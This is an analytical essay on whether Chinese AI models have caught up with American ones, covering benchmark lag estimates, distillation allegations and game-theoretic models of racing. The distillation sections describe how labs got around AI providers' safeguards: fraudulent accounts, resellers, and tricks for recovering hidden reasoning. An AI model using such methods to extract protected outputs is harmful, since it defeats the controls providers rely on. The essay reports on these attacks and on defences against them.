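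The lag then shortened again. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.22 in January 2026, 5.7 months after GPT-5 reached that level. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.60 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level.

### CAISI's eight months

DeepSeek released its next large model, V4 Pro, on 24 April 2026. A week later CAISI, the US government's testing centre, concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

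CAISI also uses item response theory, but a simpler version that works with individual tasks. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ). The odds of success, meaning the probability of solving a task divided by the probability of failing, are then:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\theta - \delta}$$

When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI stretched the scale so that each extra 200 points triples the odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day before it, scored 1260:

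$$3^{(1260-800)/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time, and 58% of the time if V4 Pro solves it one time in ten. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could easily be as low as 10 or as high as 16.

This ratio is an average across very different fields, and V4 Pro is much weaker in some than in others:

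| Benchmark | Field | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

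V4 Pro is close to GPT-5.5 at mathematics and science but far behind on the last three tests. Two of those, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public, so developers cannot easily train for them.

DeepSeek reported very different results. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 999, which implies three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task, and judged V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, were closer to DeepSeek's. Using the firm's index, yaroslavvb's tracker matches V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, and puts the lag at 2.2 months, the smallest in the tracker.

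There are some good objections to CAISI's figure. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and V4 Pro's results in hacking and abstract puzzles came from one benchmark each, so two tests on which it did badly made up 40% of the result. CAISI also ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. It used simple agent software and a fixed token budget, and admits that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. These conditions were the same for every model, but they could lower a model's scores more if its developer had tuned it for different software. Finally, CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing governments, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests.

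In CAISI's favour, it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which ones to publish. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on its own rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain its findings. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, probably because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Eight months could well be too long for the overall gap, but two months looks too short for work that V4 Pro's developers had not prepared it for.

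### Stanford's 2.7%

The most respectable support for the parity claim came in April 2026 from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which is produced outside AI safety circles. It found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7% in March. Claude scored 1,503, which implies a score of about 1,464 for the Chinese model.

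These scores come from a leaderboard on which people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Under the usual convention, 400 points means ten times the odds of winning, so a lead of 39 points gives:

$$10^{39/400} \approx 1.25$$

With odds of 1.25 to 1, voters would prefer Claude's answer in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. That is a fairly small lead, but the 2.7% figure doesn't measure its size because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. The same calculation on CAISI's scores would give GPT-5.5 a 58% lead over V4 Pro, which is just as meaningless.

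The votes are also a weak measure of the ability to solve hard problems. Most people bring requests that any leading model can handle, and choose on tone, layout or length. If two models can both write a decent email, the votes will be close even if one is much better at mathematical research. Voters are also poor judges of answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. The leaderboard is a reasonable guide to which chatbot people like, which matters commercially, but it doesn't measure how many months China is behind.

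The gap had also grown, according to Stanford's figures. In February 2025, R1 trailed the leading American model by 0.4%, or about six points. With a lead of that size, the American model would win 51 of every 100 votes. If the leaderboard is a measure of parity, China was closer to it in the month after R1's release than a year later.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The argument over whether China had caught up started again on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

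scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent, and that none covered long documents, hacking or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Using the benchmarks available at the time, scaling01 estimated K3's ECI score at 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same method applied to Artificial Analysis's index gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, K3's strongest areas.

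The two indexes also lead to opposite forecasts. If past trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027, but on the ECI they would never catch up.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author outside safety circles, compared R1 and both of these Kimi models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. For each model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first closed model that scored at least as high. R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind.

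*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October. Counting from that day, it was only 52 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Artificial Analysis's other index ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. No open-weight model had been so close to the top before.

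Five days after the weights came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. On 3 December it scored 368 on the Progress Index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro. By then K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, only because a month had passed without a better Chinese model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Chinese companies therefore trail the best closed models but lead the world in open-weight ones.

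K3.1 Pro also beat one of scaling01's forecasts, at least on the Progress Index. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access, in late December 2026, and no earlier than 7 November. K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the index in October, and Fable 5 has nearly the same ECI score as Mythos Preview. The Progress Index may favour Chinese models, so this is weaker evidence than an ECI score would be.

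### The lag in cybersecurity

Chinese models are further behind in hacking, one of the abilities governments worry about most. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on this index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the same figure on 23 October, the day K3.1 Pro became available. This fits CAISI's finding that V4 Pro scored worst in hacking.

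Although the gap between models matters in a contest between countries, a model six months behind the leader can still be dangerous, because the harm it can do depends on its own capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received.

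### Whether the lag shrank

The table lists the estimates by date. Where an ECI row gives a range, its two ends are based on the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese one, in that order.

| Date | Model | Scale | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | ECI | 1.5–4.3 |
| January 2025 | R1 | Progress Index | 4.3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-Thinking | ECI | 3.3–4.0 |
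| Average, 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight model | ECI | 3 |
| Average, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese model | ECI | 7 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | ECI | 5.7–6.6 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government tests | 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| Average, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | ECI | 4 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI (estimate) | 4.4–5.3 |
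| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6–7 |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2.1 |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3.1 |

The averages of three and seven months cover almost the same period but measure different things. The open-weight average, which Epoch AI published in October 2025, includes American open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. By Raschka's count, that model was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, when Chinese models were further back. By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the four-month average for January to May is in effect a figure for China.

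That average also depends on a generous rule for when an open-weight model counts as level with an older American one. Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the American one's, the average rises from four months to six.

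Most of the differences between neighbouring rows of the table come from the scale used, so the rows shouldn't be read in order as a trend. On the Progress Index, the lag at release fell from 4.3 months for R1 to 3.1 for Kimi K3 and 2.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the ECI, it grew after R1, peaked around the turn of 2026 and then fell, but it was still slightly longer for Kimi K3 than for R1. The table has no CAISI estimate for R1 to compare with CAISI's eight-month figure. Because the two series differ in direction and each changes by only a few months, the fairest summary is that the lag stayed about the same.

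Even if the lag in months stays constant, the difference in ability can grow, because American models have been improving faster than before. The best American ECI score rose by about one point a month from December 2024 to November 2025. From June to November 2026 it rose from 160 to 174, or almost three points a month. At that later pace, a three-month lag amounts to eight points, compared with about seven points for a seven-month lag at the earlier pace.

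Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1 has an ECI score of 166. If K3.1 Pro would also score 166, it was eight points behind Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch AI also found an average gap of eight points for the first five months of 2026, when the average lag was four months. So the lag may have become a little shorter without Chinese models getting closer in ability. The comparison is rough because these scores come from different editions of the index, but the American speed-up is too large to result from recalculation.

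### What unreleased models do to the figures

All of these estimates compare the models that companies have released, and companies usually have better ones that they have not. For any pair of matching models, the lag between the dates when the companies actually had them is:

$$\text{true lag} = \text{published lag} + \text{American delay} - \text{Chinese delay}$$

Each delay is the time between a company having a working model and letting outsiders use it. If both companies wait equally long, the published lag is correct. If the American company waits three months longer than the Chinese one, a published lag of three months means a real lag of six.

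American companies can have a model for months before the public gets one of similar ability, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Selected organisations got it on 7 April, and the public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The public waited about three and a half months, longer than K3.1 Pro's entire lag on the Progress Index. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so the delay may be longest for the abilities that governments care about most.

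Chinese companies have delays too, and DeepSeek published results for a preview of R1 two months before the release. But scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the difference. Epoch AI also expects its figures to understate the gap, because the leading closed companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

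Delays could also create a false trend. If American companies waited longer to release models in 2026 than in 2025, the published lag would shrink without any Chinese progress. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier only because Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and predicted that talk of catching up would stop once they did. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched it on the Progress Index within eight weeks. The delays probably explain some of the apparent catch-up in July, but Moonshot was also improving quickly.

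Nobody outside the companies can tell how long the two delays were, so the true lag will stay uncertain unless companies report when they finish training each model.

### Verdict

China had not caught up by January 2025 or by December 2026. R1 was between six weeks and four months behind, and the best Chinese models since then have mostly been two to eight months behind, depending on the test.

Amodei was right that R1 made China look closer than it would be a year later, but wrong that only a few companies would be able to keep making good reasoning models. The lag returned as he expected, then shortened again after a few months.

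## The claim that R1 was copied from American models

One explanation for why R1 is so close to o1 is that DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If Chinese companies depend on such outputs, they may be able to follow American companies closely but not overtake them, because they can't learn from a better American model until it exists.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A company that can reach the teacher only over the internet sends it a prompt x and gets back an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ. It then trains the student to make that answer more likely, by reducing this quantity:

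$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. After enough examples, the student answers much as the teacher would.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. A company can also use the teacher to write practice problems or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

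American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

### The evidence about R1

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no details. It also began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release, according to the Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the accusation on Fox News the same month, according to *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, a post on the forecaster Peter Wildeford's newsletter.

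Ball relied on the allegation. He thought the chances were "strong" that DeepSeek had trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs because V3's responses often identified it as an OpenAI model, which anyone could check. In his essay, Amodei took no position on the reports and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training, although his company accused DeepSeek of distillation 13 months later.

DeepSeek has a more innocent explanation for why V3 called itself an OpenAI model. In the expanded version of its R1 paper, it said it had trained the V3 base on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text written by other models. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which V3 could have learned from indirectly. Either explanation would account for V3's behavior, so Ball's evidence doesn't favor one over the other.

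Copying is a poor explanation for R1's reasoning in particular. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers but not the steps behind them. R1-Zero also learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. If DeepSeek used outputs from American models, it more likely did so when building V3, or in the later stages that made R1 readable and useful for everyday tasks.

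Some of R1's accusers claim more than their evidence shows. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank outside AI safety circles, stated as fact in congressional testimony in April 2026 that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. He added that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1, but external data need not come from an American model.

The most official version of the charge came on 8 September 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The American security agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1. They said it had used 12 American models between then and mid-2025. At least eight of these, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1. Three of those eight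 came out after mid-2025, which is outside the agencies' own dates.

The list makes more sense as evidence about later updates to V3 and R1. It doesn't include o1, the model R1 is supposed to have copied. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning, but their detailed list of the skills it took includes things like legal work, writing and agent tasks and doesn't mention competition mathematics or contest programming, where R1 tied with o1.

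The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying such data was cheap, however. Suppose DeepSeek had bought all of R1's roughly 800,000 training samples from o1-preview, at 5,000 tokens each and the list price of $60 per million tokens:

$$800{,}000 \times 5{,}000 \times \frac{\$60}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$240{,}000$$

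That would have added about 4% to the cost. The agencies' objection is stronger if it refers to what OpenAI spent building the teacher model, which a distiller doesn't have to pay.

### The campaigns of 2026

There is far more evidence of distillation after R1. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and hidden their identity behind third-party services.

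Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed numbers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek was responsible for 150,000 of these, or about 1%. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, made over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

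The numbers were much larger in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
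| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, more than five times its entire total in the February disclosure. Part of the increase could reflect better detection, and not every exchange supplied new training data for a Chinese model. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers, though the companies also saved exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

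Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Claude returned a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, so that it could continue from that reasoning later in the conversation. The companies saved this reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into text. OpenAI described a similar campaign against its own models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, in which the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking the encryption.

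### Whether to believe the accusers

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls and used its February disclosure to argue for them. The main evidence is in the two companies' private records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic did explain how it identified the companies it accused, for instance by matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI also blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign it disrupted, but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

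The best independent support comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. In November 2024, two months before R1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training one of Alibaba's models on about 5,000 selected answers from o1. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material. These documents show that the practice is common, though they don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or Anthropic's totals.

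The accused companies have mostly not replied. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime too. On 9 September China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the charge without saying what the companies did. It said that the American agencies had no factual or legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

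### Closing off access

The American government has mainly issued warnings. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, he argued that distillers could sell products that seem as good on selected benchmarks for a fraction of the cost. Lawfare reports that in June the government planned to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist but did not do so. In July Commerce Department officials raised the issue in Chengdu with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete.

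In their September advisory, the three agencies told American companies to share intelligence and watch for suspicious accounts. They also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and can demand proof of identity. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a method distillers had used to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

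Limits on distillation are hard to enforce. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, so the distillers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some companies bought other people's saved conversations with Claude, so they never had to contact Anthropic. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks. Strict checks also put off honest customers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher from the AI safety community, told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

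### Whether copying explains the lag

A company that depended entirely on distillation would lag behind American models by the time it takes to collect a new model's outputs, train on them and release the result. That time depends little on how fast American models are improving, so the lag in months should stay roughly constant.

This roughly matches what happened in 2025 and 2026, when the lag changed little overall. But other ways of following produce the same pattern. OpenAI's release of o1 showed that long reasoning worked, and a company that rebuilt the method from that hint would also be some months behind. So a steady lag shows that Chinese companies are following, but not how they do it.

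The release dates are more informative. The three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 37 days later, on 16 July. That is long enough to collect data for the final stages of training but far too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot must already have had a strong model. Outputs from older American models could have helped Moonshot build that earlier model, but Moonshot also needed its own engineers and chips.

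R1 doesn't fit well with the view that distillation explains most of China's success. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 and couldn't see its reasoning, yet R1 was among the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. In the second half of 2025, the best Chinese models barely improved on the ECI, although the agencies say several Chinese companies were distilling American models at the time. Some of that data may not have improved Chinese models until early 2026.

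Progress after the crackdown doesn't settle the question either. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on one index in October 2026, less than eight weeks after Anthropic introduced its new defences. Moonshot could still have trained Kimi on the 23 million exchanges it made from May to July, or on the outputs of another company's model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot were among the companies looking to extract the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Chinese companies' access to American models became harder but never stopped, so no one has yet seen how they would do without it.

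Hacking ability offers the closest thing to a test of how Chinese models fare when access to American models is restricted. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Chinese models lag further behind in hacking than in most fields, as one would expect if access matters. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro was already weak at hacking in April, before Fable existed, so Fable's safeguards can't be the whole reason.

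An experiment would be more convincing. A laboratory could take two copies of an open-weight model, train one on a few million exchanges with Claude, and train the other by reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute. Anthropic says its research found that distillation gives a "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it didn't publish the size of the gain. Taboga calls the effectiveness and cost of distillation "still-unresolved".

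### What each side makes of it

Hawks conclude that the United States must close off access to its models as well as its chips. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank outside AI safety circles, describes distillation as a way around export controls. Anthropic argues that much of China's fast progress depends on American models, and that people are wrong to take it as proof that the controls have failed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

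Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. This argument is only partly convincing, because the teacher model runs on American companies' chips, and training a student model on its answers can take fairly little compute. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 755 billion tokens, or 5% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Chips matter much more for building a student good enough to benefit from distillation, and for the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

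The same evidence can support the opposite policy. If a rival can pick up much of a model's ability from its answers, the American lead is less valuable than it looks, because it starts to shrink once a company sells the model widely. Companies could protect the lead by keeping their best models private, but they would lose sales. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private and has seen no distillation attempts against it. Ball also argued that R1's reasoning method was a discovery, and that a discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". This gives cooperation advocates a reason to doubt that either country could keep a decisive lead for long.

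A large advantage of the hawkish reading is that it makes a prediction. If Chinese companies depend on the outputs of American models, they should fall further behind as the new defences take effect. Ahmed reported in November 2026 that the distillation crackdown and export controls together might put them as much as nine months behind. The companies that distilled most should slip furthest, even compared with rivals that have similar chips. If a Chinese company built a model clearly better than any American one across a broad range of tests, copying alone could not explain it.

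### Verdict

DeepSeek may well have trained V3 or R1 partly on the outputs of American models, but the public evidence doesn't prove it, and copying is unlikely to be the main source of R1's reasoning ability. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models on a huge scale in 2026, although much of it comes from their competitors. Distillation probably helped them keep up, but nobody has shown how far behind they would be without it, or that it prevents them from taking the lead.

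## The claim that racing makes less sense when the two sides are close

Six weeks after R1's release, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the closer two rivals are in a dangerous competition, the more both gain by ending it. Many Americans instead took R1 as a reason to race China harder. Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong who has worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston.

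They did not think R1 proved that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced the stronger o3. They argue that the two countries should race less if they are level.

### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib describe a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may reasonably race an opponent who has all ten miles to go. If both start at mile zero and have no other choice, both should run as fast as they can. But Goldstein and Salib think it is obviously better for the runners to cancel the race, if they can agree to, and keep what they have.

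The winner of the AI race would gain economic and military dominance, and the loser would have to live under it. A country that is far ahead can mostly ignore the risk of losing, but when the two sides are close, winning and losing are both likely. A country that dislikes risk should therefore become less willing to race as its rival catches up. By cooperating, each country would give up its chance of dominance but could still get faster growth and medical advances from AI.

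### The odds at which racing pays

Call the value of winning W, the value of losing L, the value of a truce T, and a country's chance of winning p. Racing beats the truce when:

$$pW + (1-p)L > T, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{T-L}{W-L}$$

If each country values winning at 100, a truce at 70 and losing at 0, racing makes sense only for a country with more than a 70% chance of winning.

| American chance of winning | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who prefers a truce |
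|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | China only |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | Both |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | Both |

With these values, both countries prefer a truce whenever the American chance is between 30% and 70%, so the argument doesn't need exact parity.

The argument does require a high value for the truce, because at parity a truce is better than racing only if it is worth more than the midpoint between winning and losing. The truce looks obviously better in the footrace because almost anyone would put an ordinary life much closer to $50 million than to death. But a hawk who values a world shared with the Chinese Communist Party at 40 should race even at parity.

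The chance of winning is also hard to estimate. In spring 2026 Chinese models were only months behind, but American companies had about six times as much compute. If compute determines who wins, the American chance could be well above 70% even when the models are nearly equal.

In the first row of the table, where the US has a large lead, China expects only 10 from racing. In their April 2025 follow-up essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib warned that a country this far behind has a strong incentive to attack before its rival finishes. If that is right, racing from far ahead is less attractive than the table suggests.

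### Why parity makes cheating tempting

Economists often study competitions with a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which each side's odds of winning are proportional to its effort. If two rivals are even and one works 10% harder, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%. If it already has a 90% chance, the same extra effort adds only 0.8 percentage points. Rivals therefore spend most when they are level. If each picks the best response to the other, each one spends:

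$$p(1-p)(W-L)$$

With the values above, the effort is 25 at parity and 9 when one side has a 90% chance of winning. After subtracting its effort, a country at parity expects 50 − 25 = 25 from the race, compared with 70 from a truce. So parity strengthens the case for a truce, but it also makes cheating more tempting, because a small secret programme is most likely to change who wins when the rivals are evenly matched.

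Goldstein and Salib reach a different conclusion about effort in races with "momentum", where each step ahead is worth more than the last, as might happen if AI sped up its own development. In their example, a country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's gets an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better gets an extra 20%, so the second five points of lead add 15%. A step ahead is therefore worth least when the two sides are tied, and the country already in front has the most reason to push.

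The footrace and the momentum example can't both describe the same race, because an inch at the finish decides the footrace but is worth almost nothing in the momentum example. The momentum example also covers only what a lead is worth today. If a 1% lead doubled every six months, it would reach 16% after two years and, on the example's curve, be worth 256 times as much. A country that expected this would compete hard for the first 1% and would struggle to trust a rival not to do the same.

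### Safety in a close race

Neither calculation so far includes the danger that most worries AI safety researchers, which is that the winner loses control of the AI it built. Three of these researchers, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled this danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team builds the AI, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to that team's safety level. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

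Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s minus the gap in capability. It will do this whenever s − gap is more than (1 − e)s, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is:

$$s = \frac{\text{gap}}{e} \quad (\text{up to } 1)$$

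With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. At exact parity, safety falls to zero for both teams.

This supports Goldstein and Salib's conclusion without assuming that either side dislikes risk. It also suggests that a big enough danger would make even the side that is ahead want a truce. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning, a disaster is as bad as losing, and a truce avoids the disaster altogether. Racing is then worth less than the truce's 70 once the chance of disaster exceeds 22%.

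Under the formula, the race becomes safer if the gap widens, which is what hawks want, or if enmity falls, so that each side minds less if the other succeeds. Halving the enmity in the example has the same effect as doubling the gap. But export controls that widen the gap may also increase enmity.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger generally rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Rivals who learn that they are nearly level feel more pressure to skimp on precautions. An agreement that showed Washington and Beijing how close they were could therefore do harm unless it also showed each side the other's precautions.

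### The joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib proposed a laboratory that the two governments would own and run together. They rejected disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses its benefits to science and medicine, whereas a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else. They pointed out that models are easy to copy, so the leading country could end the race at any time by sharing its best model. But the other country would have to trust it, since a government could secretly develop a better model and share a worse one.

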